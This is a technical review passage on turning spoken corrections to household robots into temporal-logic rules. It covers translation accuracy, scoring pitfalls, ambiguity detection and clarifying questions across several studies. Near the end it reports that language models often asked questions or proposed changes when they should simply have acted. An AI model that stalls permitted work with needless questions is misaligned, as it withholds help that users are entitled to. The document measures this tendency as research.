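*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose how often the translations should be correct. The system builds a formula one operator or proposition at a time and requests help when the next one is uncertain. It sets the threshold for these requests with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to decide how many possible answers to keep.

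The researchers first collected 200 robot tasks with known formulas. At each step of each formula, they asked two language models for the next item ten times and recorded how often each model gave the right one. A task's score is 1 minus the lowest of these frequencies. For a target of 95%, the threshold q is the 191st-smallest of the 200 scores, and for 99% it is the 199th. When translating a new sentence, the system keeps every answer with a frequency of at least 1 − q.

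Suppose q is 0.7 and the system has reached the partial formula G((v∧c). If the main model outputs → six times and ∧ four times, both symbols pass the 30% cut-off, so the system queries the second model. If only one symbol passes with both models, the system uses it. If both symbols do, the user chooses between them. If neither does, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

Sundarsingh and colleagues proved that the chance of a correct translation is at least the chosen target if new sentences come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and the user picks the right answer whenever it is among the options. On delivery tasks like those used for calibration, the system was right 99.24% of the time with a target of 99%. The user had to help with 4% of the formulas, or 36.5% when the researchers removed the second model. On other kinds of task, such as relaying messages or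 answering questions, the system was right only 84.5% of the time with the same target.

Both assumptions are doubtful for a parent correcting a home robot. Corrections leave out more than instructions do, and a parent may use words differently from the people who wrote the calibration formulas. Sundarsingh and colleagues mention this difference in usage for the word "while", which can affect how much of a task must happen in order. The parent would also have to choose between symbols such as → and ∧, which few people could do without an interface that explained them.

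The guarantee is also an average over all sentences, so if exceptions made up 1% of them, a system could mistranslate every exception and still meet a 99% target. A designer who cares about exceptions would need to calibrate on them separately.

### What counts as a correct formula

An accuracy figure can come from at least three different tests. The strictest, exact match, compares formulas symbol by symbol, so it counts some correct translations as wrong. For example, if the reference answer is G¬(v∧c), it rejects G(c → ¬v), although the two formulas permit the same traces.

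A test for logical equivalence accepts any formula that permits exactly the same traces as the reference. A program can run this test if both formulas use the same names for their propositions. But the test still treats the reference's meaning as the only correct one. For example, LTLGuard translated a requirement that a system "eventually reach a safe state" as F(safe). This counted as an error because the reference was GF(safe), which requires the system to keep returning to safety, though many people would accept F(safe).

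Human judges can allow for such differences. On the 36 hard sentences, with overlapping examples removed, LTLGuard scored 50% against the reference formulas and 64% when Andresel and colleagues also accepted other plausible readings. But judges may disagree about what is plausible, and the higher score could include formulas that a particular speaker didn't mean.

The names of the measures can also be misleading. In Ma and colleagues' paper, "exact match" means that two experts agreed that a formula was equivalent to the reference, and "binary accuracy" means that its symbols were identical to the reference's. The paper reports exact match for the aerospace requirements and binary accuracy for the academic benchmark, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

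Benchmarks that start from formulas can also contain English sentences that misstate those formulas. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated formulas at random, turned them into English with fixed rules, and had language models paraphrase the results. They then reviewed the paraphrases that no tested model had translated correctly. They rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points. This removed many bad test sentences, but a faulty paraphrase could have stayed in if at least one model translated it correctly.

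A literal translation can also differ from what people mean. One example in the prompt pairs "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" with prop1 → G prop2. No G covers the whole formula, so it applies only if prop1 is true at the first step. A parent who says "if a child comes in, stay off from then on" means the rule to apply whenever the child arrives, which is G(c → G¬v). A translator that followed ordinary usage would score lower on such a benchmark.

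None of these measures reflects how harmful a mistake is. If the correct rule is G¬(v∧c), then G¬v and F¬(v∧c) both count as one error, although G¬v stops the robot from ever vacuuming and F¬(v∧c) lets it vacuum beside a child at every step but one. For corrections, it would be more informative to report separately how often a translation permits what the speaker wanted to forbid and how often it forbids what the speaker wanted to allow.

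### Error rates on recent models

The main results vary widely:

| Study | Sentences | Translator | Judged by | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900 sentences based on random formulas | Claude Opus 4.7 | logical equivalence | 68–69% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Robot navigation between coloured regions | Claude Opus 4.7 | logical equivalence | 48% |
| *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* | 15 requirements from software documents | GPT 5.2, the best of six models | people | 83% |
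| Ma and colleagues | 112 aerospace requirements | GPT-4o alone | experts | 44% |
| Ma and colleagues | The same requirements | GPT-4o with Req2LTL | experts | 88% |
| Sundarsingh and colleagues | Delivery tasks similar to the calibration tasks | GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, with user help | people | 99% |
| Sundarsingh and colleagues | Unfamiliar kinds of task | The same system | people | 84.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the newest models tested here, scored 63–67% on the random formulas. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current translators probably make fewer errors.

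The random formulas are also much harder than most corrections. Drawn as a tree, the largest has 80 nodes, and the deepest has nine nested temporal operators. The parent's ban, G¬(v∧c), has five nodes and one temporal operator. Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested, so a model should be more accurate on a simple ban than on the average random formula.

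To separate these effects, the researchers fitted a statistical model for each language model. The best predictor of failure was the size of the automaton needed to check the formula. With the other measures held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in automaton size multiplied the odds of a correct translation by about 0.44. The same increase multiplied the odds by 0.65 for the size of the formula's simplest version, 0.77 for nesting, and 0.91 for sentence length. The effect of sentence length was statistically significant for only one of the five language models. A parent who states a simple ban in a long sentence may therefore cause fewer errors than one who puts two exceptions and a deadline in a short sentence.

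The drop to 48% on the navigation task shows that translation is harder when the model must also connect phrases about coloured regions to the right propositions. In the main benchmark, the sentences already contained labels such as prop_1. Translation was clearly the system's weak point. When a requirement was translated correctly and the planner supported it, the planner found a working controller 97% of the time, and every controller it found satisfied its formula.

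Earlier work reported accuracy of about 95–100% on a smaller benchmark called VLTL. When Bayat and colleagues tested their five models on requirements from that benchmark, the best score was 76%. Their models were recent and strong, so the difference probably comes from the prompts, the wording or the scoring. Very high figures from any one benchmark therefore deserve some caution.

The 15 requirements in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* are closer to ordinary writing. Six models translated each requirement five times, giving 450 formulas. Average accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The range rose to 87–93% when a requirement counted as correct if any of a model's five attempts was correct. Someone who understands the formulas would have to pick out the correct attempt, so the single-attempt figures are more realistic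 for a household.

Accuracy varied widely between requirements, which the averages don't show. All 30 translations were correct for a long requirement about retrying a failed call until one of several things happened. Only five of 30 were correct for a short one that allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Eight of 30 were correct for another short one, under which the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen.

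This is a problem for corrections because the two hardest requirements both concern who may do what, and when. The correction "You may if an adult is there" has the same form, since it permits vacuuming near children in one situation and leaves it forbidden in the others. The study's 15 requirements are too few to give a reliable error rate for permissions, but a model's overall score probably overstates how well it handles permissions.

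The study also found that badly formulated propositions were among the models' most common errors, although Ma and colleagues had found that models are good at extracting propositions. The two results are compatible because Ma and colleagues counted whether the expected propositions were present, while the later study also penalized propositions that combined several conditions or had logic hidden inside them. The later study also found 23 formulas that could be true when the requirement was violated, and 18 that lacked a temporal operator.

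### Mistakes that matter for corrections

Some mistakes are especially likely to change what a correction permits. In this table, h means the robot is at its charger and k means the living room is clean.

| Mistake | Correction | Intended formula | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed implication | "You may vacuum, except near children" | G(c → ¬v) | G(¬c → v) |
| "Unless" misread as "until" | "Never vacuum near children unless an adult is there" | G((v∧c) → a) | ¬(v∧c) U a |
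| Wrong scope | "Go to your charger and stay there" | F(h ∧ Gh) | Fh ∧ Gh |
| G for F | "Don't leave the living room dirty" | Fk | Gk |

The reversed implication in the first row requires the robot to vacuum whenever no child is near and places no limit on vacuuming when one is. Over three steps, the right and wrong formulas each permit 216 traces but share only 64. Models made a similar mistake with the manual override. GPT 5-mini wrote G((m∧¬e∧¬h₂) → Xp), where m means that the automatic mode is selected, e and h₂ are the two excluded conditions, and p means that manual override is permitted. If either excluded condition holds, the left side is false and the implication is true whatever p is. The formula therefore allows the override in the situations where the requirement forbids it.

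"Unless" is difficult because it can introduce either a condition that applies at every moment or an event that ends the rule. The parent means it as a condition, so the robot may vacuum near a child only while an adult is present. The "until" version lifts the ban permanently as soon as an adult appears. It permits 72 three-step traces in which the adult leaves and the robot then vacuums beside an unattended child. It also forbids the 27 harmless traces in which no adult ever comes and the robot never vacuums near a child, because U requires the adult to arrive eventually.

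Ma and colleagues describe a case where experts preferred to read "unless" as "until". A spacecraft had to average the readings of two navigation units unless it switched to one unit or regained its GPS signal. GPT-4o treated the two events as conditions, and the researchers marked its formula wrong. That formula and the experts' reference disagree only if the spacecraft leaves dual-unit mode before either event, or if neither event ever happens. Even the expert reference is debatable in the second case, because it is violated although the requirement doesn't guarantee that GPS will return.

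Scope errors come from misplaced brackets. Sundarsingh and colleagues report that these errors accounted for most of the mistakes in their tests on delivery tasks. When told to go to a monument, take a picture and stay there, their main model put the staying part outside F, so the formula required the robot to be at the monument from the first step. Similarly, Fh ∧ Gh requires the vacuuming robot to be at its charger at every step, including the first, so a robot that still has to go there has already broken the rule.

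Confusing G ("always") with F ("eventually") can turn a goal into a requirement the robot can't meet. If the living room starts out dirty, Gk ("the living room is always clean") is already false, and cleaning can't make it true. LTLGuard made this mistake when it translated "No message is left undelivered" as G(delivered), although it translated "Every message is eventually delivered" correctly. People often phrase corrections negatively, so developers should test negative and positive versions of the same request.

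A program can catch some of these errors by checking that a permission forbids nothing new. G(¬c → v) fails this test because it forbids the robot from standing idle in an empty house. The "until" formula also fails if it replaces the old ban, because it forbids the 27 harmless traces. The test would miss a variant in which the adult does not have to arrive, but the separate check for vacuuming beside an unattended child would catch it.

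### Translating an edit

All these studies translate sentences into new formulas. A system that handles corrections must also decide what to do with the rules already in force. A designer can ask the language model for three different outputs.

The simplest translation is a formula for the correction alone, which the system adds to the rule set. This works for a new ban stated in full, such as "never vacuum near children". It fails for "you may if an adult is there", because the sentence doesn't name the activity and adding a formula can't loosen the old ban.

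The model could instead write out the whole rule set again. It could then use the old rules to interpret the correction, and it could loosen a ban directly. But every rule it rewrites is another chance for error. Suppose there are 20 rules and the model has a 95% chance of translating each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per rule, it is about 82%. A model that copies existing formulas should do better than one that translates all the original sentences again, and a program can check whether any rules not covered by the correction have changed.

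Andresel and colleagues observed a related problem when LTLGuard translated three requirements together. After they reworded one as "requests are never granted", the best-scoring version of the system translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". A robot given these rules would only have to obey one of them. Keeping the rules as separate entries in a list would prevent this mistake.

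The third option is an explicit edit, such as "replace rule 4, G¬(v∧c), with G((v∧c) → a)". A conventional program makes the change and leaves everything else alone. The model can still choose the wrong rule or write a bad replacement, but the mistake affects only one entry, and the parent has only one change to check. In household-robot tests by Stoyanchev and colleagues, the model similarly interpreted interruptions better when it could keep the rest of a plan without writing it out again.

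More direct evidence for explicit edits comes from a system that doesn't use formulas. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses corrections to change the features a robot considers when it plans, such as its distance from a laptop. The robot learns from demonstrations how much each feature matters. FLEX can add a missing feature, generalise one that is too specific, or mask one that is irrelevant. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds distance from the laptop, generalises it to electronic devices, and masks a feature about a nearby bowl.

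The researchers compared FLEX with a version that asked the same language model, GPT-4o, to produce the whole updated feature set at once. They used seven navigation scenarios in a simulated grid and scored behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in every scenario. The other version scored between 0.64 and 0.99, and its lowest score came in the simplest case, where it only had to add one feature. In a simulated robot-arm task with five corrections in a row, FLEX maintained its performance while the alternatives got worse with more corrections.

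These results favour explicit edits, but the researchers designed the seven scenarios around FLEX's own three operations. A 12-person study also found that participants thought FLEX understood their intentions better than two simpler methods did. Neither method regenerated the whole feature set, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice the difference between explicit edits and regeneration.

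FLEX's operations would need changes before they could edit norms. Adding a feature makes a robot take something into account, whereas adding a formula can forbid behaviour. Generalising "laptop" to "electronic devices" makes a ban stricter but a permission looser. For example, if a parent allows vacuuming near one calm child, the robot shouldn't extend that permission to every child. FLEX also has no operation for adding an exception. It can't use a correction such as "stay even further away" to adjust how much a feature matters, so it offers little guidance on changing a threshold from two metres to three.

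The translation studies didn't have models change an existing rule set, so their error rates are only indirect evidence about corrections. A direct test would give the translator a rule set, a recent trace and a correction, and compare the behaviour the edited rules permit with what the speaker wanted. It would need to include many permissions and exceptions, as well as cases where another rule still blocks behaviour the speaker has just allowed.

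## Ambiguous corrections and questions that settle them

Some corrections have more than one reading, and a translator that returns a single formula gives the parent no sign that there was a choice to make. Suppose the parent says, "stop vacuuming when a child comes near". This could mean either of two rules:

- Pause: G¬(v∧c). The robot must be off while a child is near and may start again when the child leaves.
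- Stay off: G(c → G¬v). Once a child has been near, the robot may not vacuum again for the rest of the job.

The pause rule is the familiar ban, which permits 216 of the 512 three-step traces. The stay-off rule forbids every trace the pause rule forbids and 56 more, so it permits 160.

The robot's record doesn't show which rule was meant, because vacuuming beside the child at step 1 that afternoon in the living room breaks both. This will often happen, since a behaviour that provokes a correction tends to violate every plausible reading of it. Both rules also pass the check that a prohibition allows nothing new.

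A distinguishing trace is an example behaviour that one candidate rule permits and another forbids. A program can find one by searching for a trace that satisfies G¬(v∧c) but not G(c → G¬v). In the first step of the shortest such trace, a child is near and the robot is off. In the second, the child has left and the robot is vacuuming. The robot can then ask the parent, "If a child walks past and leaves, may I start vacuuming again?", so the parent never has to read a formula. "Yes" selects the pause rule and "no" selects the stay-off rule.

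The question works only if one of the two rules is right. A parent who wants the robot to wait ten minutes after the child leaves would have to answer "not straight away", which fits neither rule. The word "near" needs a different kind of question because it is vague, meaning that it leaves out a detail the formula needs. The simplest question is to ask for a distance.

### Readings that come from sentence structure

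Some ambiguity comes from how the words in a sentence group together. "Never vacuum or play music near children" could forbid both activities near children, or it could forbid vacuuming altogether and music only near children. With m for "the robot is playing music", the readings are G¬((v∨m)∧c) and G¬v ∧ G¬(m∧c). The first permits 125 three-step traces over v, m and c, and the second, which is stricter, permits 27.

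Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, keep all such groupings instead of picking one. Their method has three steps:

1. A parser that uses a combinatory categorial grammar returns up to 40 ways of grouping the sentence, each with a score.
2. Fixed templates turn each grouping into a formula. "Reach X" becomes F, "avoid X" becomes G¬, and "while" becomes ∧. Because the templates never change, any difference between the formulas comes from the grouping.
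3. The program rewrites the formulas in a standard form, merges duplicates and adds their scores together.

For "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", the method returns two formulas. The first, F[0,10]B ∨ (F[0,10]C ∧ G[0,10]¬A), requires the robot to avoid A only if it goes to C, and has 68% of the total score. The second, F[0,10](B∨C) ∧ G[0,10]¬A, requires the robot to avoid A either way, and has 32%.

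The researchers tried 12 sentences. Seven had a single reading, and the method returned one formula for each. The other five had 14 readings between them by the researchers' own count, and the method found them all. They also prompted ChatGPT to list the readings of these five:

| Task, ending in "while avoiding A" | Readings | Top reading's share of the score | Readings ChatGPT found |
|---|---|---|---|
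| Reach B or C, same deadline | 2 | 68% | 2 |
| Reach B or C, different deadlines | 2 | 86% | 2 |
| Reach B, then C | 2 | 99% | 0 |
| Reach B, then C, then D | 3 | 93% | 3 |
| Reach B, then C or D | 5 | 50% | 4 |

Of the 14 formulas ChatGPT returned, 11 matched a reference reading. Its main failure was in temporal anchoring, where it started a time interval at the wrong moment. In the third task, the robot has 10 seconds to reach B and then 15 to reach C. One correct formula is F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15]C ∧ G[0,15]¬A), in which the robot must avoid A for 15 seconds after reaching B. ChatGPT wrote F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15](C ∧ G[0,15]¬A)). Its brackets start the 15 seconds of avoidance when the robot reaches C, so the robot may drive through A on the way there. Fushimi and colleagues point out that a different prompt might have given better results.

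The scores don't reliably show which reading the speaker meant. They come from a parser trained to group English words, which has no information about the places involved. In the third task, the parser gives 99% of the score to the reading in which the robot avoids A only between B and C. If A were a flight of stairs, the speaker would almost certainly want the robot to avoid it from the start.

Fixed templates also miss readings that don't depend on grouping. Both formulas for the first task make the robot avoid A for the full 10 seconds in at least one case, even if it reaches C after four seconds. Somebody who says "reach C while avoiding A" may want the robot to avoid A only on the way to C. The method also needs explicit time limits, which few corrections contain, and its templates mainly cover reaching and avoiding places. Since the researchers chose the 12 sentences to illustrate particular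 patterns, the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the method would work on everyday speech.

Words such as "every" and "a" can also make a correction ambiguous. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, 2026) gives the example "Every agent can prevent a breach", which might refer to one particular breach or a different one for each agent. Similarly, a parent who says "you may vacuum if an adult is watching every child" might accept one adult watching all the children or want an adult for each child. The proposition *a* can't express the difference, so the system would need new propositions to write both formulas.

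### ClarifySTL's two rounds of questions

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, deal with vagueness first and ambiguity second, before any final translation. They divide the problems into five types, which could all occur in corrections to the vacuuming robot:

| Type | Possible correction | What the system needs to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal vagueness | "Switch off soon after a child comes in" | How soon? |
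| Numerical vagueness | "Stay well away from children" | How far away? |
| Conditional-logic vagueness | "Adult there, vacuuming" | Is the adult a condition for vacuuming, or a reason to start? |
| Referential ambiguity | "If the dog is near a child, keep away from it" | Away from the dog or the child? |
| Semantic ambiguity | "Stop vacuuming when a child comes near" | Until the child leaves, or for the rest of the job? |

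The researchers trained a small language model, LLaMA 3-8B, to detect vagueness, using requirements that GPT-4o had deliberately made vague, for example by changing "speed exceeds 50" to "speed is high". When the detector finds a vague requirement, GPT-4o receives it with the type of vagueness and some worked examples, and writes a question about the missing detail. GPT-4o then rewrites the requirement to include the user's answer. The detector checks the new version, and the process repeats until nothing is missing.

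A second detector then looks for ambiguity. If it finds any, GPT-4o translates the sentence into a formula several times, with enough randomness for different readings to appear. It turns each formula back into English, compares these descriptions with the original sentence, and writes a question about the point on which they differ. For the parent's sentence, one description might be "never vacuums while a child is near" and another "never vacuums again after a child has been near". The question should then be about whether vacuuming is allowed once the child leaves.

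GPT-4o asked much better questions when it compared English descriptions than when it compared formulas. Judges with STL experience found that 94.6% of its questions identified the real ambiguity when it compared descriptions, compared with 67.1% when it compared formulas and 45.6% when it had only a few examples to follow. Three candidate formulas were about enough, and adding more eventually made the questions worse.

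Because the candidates all come from one model, a reading the model never produces can't lead to a question. Fushimi and colleagues' parser is more dependable here, but only for ambiguity that comes from grouping. A system could use candidates from both the model and the parser.

### How well ClarifySTL works

On a test set built in the same way as the training data, the detectors were right 91.1% of the time for vagueness and 93.1% for ambiguity. Three computer science students with some training in STL scored 79.3% on vagueness and 72.0% on ambiguity. The best general-purpose model scored 67.6% on vagueness, and no general-purpose model scored above 55% on ambiguity. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude-4-Sonnet, so current ones may do better.

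Fang and colleagues then measured whole translations on two benchmarks of written requirements. Their main score is the share of symbols that match the reference formula position by position. ClarifySTL scored 67% and 71%, compared with 53% and 57% for KGST, the best earlier system. On sample signals, ClarifySTL's formulas gave the same result as the reference 83% and 85% of the time, compared with 70% and 74% for KGST's. Part of this gain comes from information that users added, since KGST had only the original sentence.

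A fairer comparison is with general-purpose models that also asked questions. For requirements with a known flaw, people judged 91–98% of ClarifySTL's formulas correct, depending on the benchmark and the type of flaw. Claude-4-Sonnet, which found the flaws and wrote the questions itself, scored 61–82%.

Badly chosen questions can be worse than none. Asking questions raised the symbol-match scores of all five general-purpose models by about 4 to 6 points on one benchmark but lowered them by about 1 to 3 points on the other. The results for these models only partly support Fang and colleagues' conclusion that interactive methods do better than direct translation.

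ClarifySTL took an average of 3.7 rounds of questions per requirement. When the researchers replaced its method for writing questions about vagueness with a simpler prompt, the average rose to 6.5 rounds and accuracy fell. Even 3.7 rounds is a lot for a parent shouting a correction across a room. The ten people who answered the questions were graduate students and researchers with at least three years' experience of STL, and they were clarifying written requirements. ClarifySTL also reads one sentence at a time, without the robot's recent behaviour or existing rules, so it couldn't identify what "that" refers to in "never do that".

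### A good question followed by a wrong formula

Fang and colleagues' worked example shows how an answer can get lost after the user has given it. The requirement concerns two signals between seconds 10 and 150. If x₁ exceeds 0.2, then x₂ "will decrease for the next 30 seconds". ClarifySTL first asks what value x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

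F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5).

The question about the 30 seconds was a good one, but the formula doesn't reflect the answer. No other temporal operator encloses G[0,30], so its 30 seconds run from time zero. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the user wants x₂ to be low from second 100 to second 130. The formula instead requires x₂ to be low from second 0 to second 30 and places no limit on it after second 100. ChatGPT made a similar anchoring error in the route-planning task.

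Moving the trigger and the response inside one operator would correct the window's start time: G[10,150]((x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)). This version is stricter than the user's "first time" because it starts a 30-second window at every moment when x₁ is above 0.2, not only the first.

The number is also unclear, because "decrease 0.5" could mean that x₂ falls by 0.5 or to 0.5. If x₂ starts at 3, a fall of 0.5 leaves it at 2.5, which the formula forbids. The system's question about the value was ambiguous, and the ambiguity detector missed this in the rewritten requirement.

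The system could have exposed the anchoring error by describing a run in which x₂ is low for the first 30 seconds, x₁ exceeds 0.2 at second 100, and x₂ then stays high, and asking whether this run is acceptable. The formula permits it, but the user would reject it. The resulting formula therefore still needs testing after the sentence has been clarified.

### Combining words with examples

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LtlTalk, a system that takes a description of a robot's task and one example of the robot doing it. LtlTalk searches for LTL formulas that fit, then asks the user to judge behaviours on which the candidates disagree. In their experiments, it needed only a few questions.

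Explanations and examples can each supply information the other lacks. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, describe a trace in which p is true at all three steps. It fits "always p", "eventually p" and "p for the first three steps", and only an explanation can show which one the person meant. Examples can also improve the translation of an explanation. Adding traces to the explanation improved ChatGPT's formulas in 10 of 17 case studies and made no difference in three. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2025), in *L\*LM*, learned automata instead of formulas and found that natural language made learning from demonstrations much more data-efficient.

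DialogueSTL applies the same idea to STL. It first appeared in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022), and *Systematic Translation from Natural Language Robot Task Descriptions to STL* (Mohammadinejad, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes the published version. The system can ask about the order of tasks, a missing detail such as which object to pick up, or a time limit. It can also ask the user to rephrase something it can't interpret.

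Given "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", DialogueSTL builds nine possible formulas with unspecified time limits. It asks the user whether the lamp must be turned on first, and a "yes" eliminates six. Two of the remaining three require the lamp to be on from the start. Only F(lamp on ∧ F(holding cube)) fits the user's demonstration, in which the robot has to go and switch the lamp on.

The demonstration also supplies negative examples. DialogueSTL adopts the "no excessive effort" principle from Gavran and colleagues: if part of the demonstration had been enough, the user would have stopped there. Every shortened version of the demonstration therefore counts as a failure to complete the task.

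That principle doesn't apply to corrections of the vacuuming robot. A ban has no finishing point, and a robot that stops early hasn't broken it. The behaviour that provoked the correction is a negative example, but its beginning may be acceptable. At step 0 of the recorded afternoon, for instance, the robot was vacuuming alone.

In a simulated grid world, Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested DialogueSTL on 142 paraphrases of its sample sentences. DialogueSTL found the right formula 72% of the time, compared with 20% for DeepSTL, an earlier translator that asked no questions and used no demonstrations. It typically asked one to three questions. A simple program that knew the right formula answered them, so these figures don't account for mistakes people might make when answering.

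DialogueSTL failed on every conditional task, including "If gate is open, close it". This is a serious weakness for handling corrections because exceptions are conditional. The researchers' example of an ambiguous command is also conditional: "If it is dark, turn on the lamp before picking up the book." If it isn't dark, the robot might be meant to pick up the book anyway or to do nothing.

### Learning a rule from distinguishing traces

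A system can also use distinguishing traces as its main source of information. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a learner for LTLf that works like this:

1. The user labels a few initial traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels and takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis.
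3. It picks another formula from the list as a rival and looks for a trace on which the two disagree. If there is none, the formulas mean the same thing, and it discards the rival without asking.
4. Otherwise, the user labels the trace, and the learner deletes every formula that disagrees with the new label. If that includes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.
5. The learner repeats steps 3 and 4 until no remaining formula differs in meaning from the hypothesis.

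The parent's sentence makes a small example if we add a third reading, which gives the robot one step to react. This is G(c → X¬v), with X as the weak next, and it permits 288 traces. Two questions are enough to separate the three rules:

| Behaviour | Pause | Stay off | One step to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child is near while the robot is off. The child leaves, and one step later the robot vacuums. | permits | forbids | permits |
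| A child comes near while the robot is vacuuming. At the next step it is off. | forbids | forbids | permits |

Suppose the pause rule is the hypothesis and the stay-off rule is the rival. The learner asks about the behaviour in the top row, and the parent accepts it, which eliminates the stay-off rule. The next rival is the reaction rule, so the learner asks about the other behaviour. If the parent accepts that too, the reaction rule replaces the pause rule. The parent might not have thought to mention reaction time, but it matters whenever a child walks up to a running robot.

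Every question eliminates at least one candidate meaning, so a list with k different meanings needs at most k − 1 questions. Roy and Huang prove that their learner finds a formula equivalent to the correct one if the correct one is on the list and the search for distinguishing traces is complete.

The learner was tested on 36 target formulas. Twenty used three abstract propositions and allowed any trace. The other 16 came from four simulated environments, including an office and a taxi service, where the learner asked only about behaviour that could occur. When it compared all candidate formulas, of which there were up to 5.1 million, the learner found every target. Beyond the ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 queries for the abstract targets and 2.5 for those from the environments.

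The figure of 2.5 probably understates how many new questions the learner asked. Roy and Huang subtract the ten initial traces from an average of 12.5, but some environment runs used only five labelled traces in total, so the initial ten must have included repeats.

A parent wouldn't label 12 to 16 traces for every correction, but wouldn't need to. The learner started with almost no information, whereas the sentence in a correction may leave only a handful of readings. LtlTalk uses the sentence to narrow the candidates in this way. Roy and Huang object that the short list may not contain the right formula, in which case no number of questions about the candidates will find it. A system could start with the short list and widen its search if the parent's answers eliminate every candidate.

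Stopping early is also risky. When the learner compared its hypothesis with only three rivals before stopping, it succeeded in 40 to 64 of 80 environment runs, depending on the order of the rivals. Sixty random traces exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas in the environments, because the wrong formulas differed from the right ones only in rare situations. For the same reason, showing a parent a few ordinary days would be a weak test of a safety rule.

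### Verbal hints

Roy and Huang's learner can also ask for hints in words. It might ask, "Does anything happen that should not happen?" and, after a "yes", ask which event and when. When it used correct answers to restrict the search, it needed 10% fewer queries for the abstract targets and 16% fewer in the environments.

Incorrect hints hurt the learner much more than correct hints helped it. When the learner restricted its search to formulas of the wrong type, it found the target in only 74 of 100 abstract runs and 43 of 80 environment runs. With a wrong statement of the requirement, it succeeded in 58 of 100 abstract runs. But when it used a wrong hint about the type only to decide which rival formulas to compare first, it still found every target, and the average number of queries changed by at most 3%.

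This is useful guidance for corrections because the parent's sentence is itself a hint, and the recogniser or translator may have got it wrong. A system that treats its first translation as certain can exclude the rule the parent wants. If the system instead uses the translation to decide what to ask about first, a mistake should only add some questions.

The experiments used a simulated teacher that always gave the correct label, and Roy and Huang assumed that hints had already been correctly translated into formulas. People make mistakes, and a single wrong label would permanently delete the right formula from the list. People also fill in details that a question leaves out. A full trace specifies at every step whether an adult is present, but the question "may I start vacuuming again?" does not. A parent who says "yes" may be picturing an afternoon with a grandparent on the sofa. If an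 adult's presence could matter, the question should mention it.

### When to act, ask or loosen

Some ambiguities make no difference to what the robot should do next. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose a rule for deciding whether a question is necessary:

- Act if some action is acceptable under every remaining possibility.
- Ask if each possibility allows an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable under all of them.
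- Relax if the constraints leave no acceptable action, by proposing the cheapest change that would allow one.

While the child is near, the pause rule and the stay-off rule both require the robot to be off, so it can switch off at once and leave the question for later. If the floor is already clean when the child leaves, the robot can stay off without asking. If the floor is still dirty and the robot has to finish the room today, the pause rule allows it to finish, but the stay-off rule makes the task impossible. Li and colleagues' rule doesn't cover cases where the possibilities differ in this way, because their tasks contain only one source of difficulty at a time. It makes sense to ask before proposing any change, since a parent who meant "pause" doesn't need to change anything.

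If the children will stay in the living room all day, the robot can't finish cleaning under either reading. Asking which one the parent meant wouldn't help, so the robot should instead propose a change, such as cleaning after bedtime.

Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 problems about dividing up objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. In half of them, the right response was to act. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors came on problems where it should have acted. It asked or proposed a change unnecessarily in about 14% of that half, and got fewer than 1% of the other half wrong. Claude-5-Sonnet had a similar bias, with 468 of its 551 errors on problems where it should have acted.

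Clearer instructions about the form of the answer reduced these errors. The researchers paired each problem that called for action with one that called for a question or a change. On half of the problems, GPT-6-Astra answered both problems in a pair correctly 85.7% of the time with the original prompts. This rose to 89.2% when the prompt specified what each kind of answer had to contain, and to 95.2% when the model also had to give evidence, such as an acceptable action under each possibility.

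For temporal-logic rules, a planner could make this decision instead of a language model. It would first look for a plan that completes the robot's tasks and satisfies every candidate formula. If one exists, the robot can follow it. If not, the planner can try each candidate separately to find out whether an answer from the parent would help.

The rule proposed by Li and colleagues deliberately ignores how likely each reading is and how annoying a question is. A robot that followed it strictly would interrupt a parent over a reading with a 1% chance of being right. A designer could account for both factors. Suppose a question causes the parent 1 unit of annoyance, an unnecessarily dirty floor causes 2, and vacuuming against the parent's wishes causes 20. If there is a 90% chance that the parent meant "pause", the expected annoyance is 0.1 × 20 = 2 from following the pause rule and 0.9 × 2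 = 1.8 from following the stay-off rule. Asking causes only 1, so the robot should ask. At 99%, the expected annoyance from following the pause rule is only 0.2, so the robot should follow it without asking. At 30%, the expected annoyance from staying off is 0.6, so the robot should stay off without asking.

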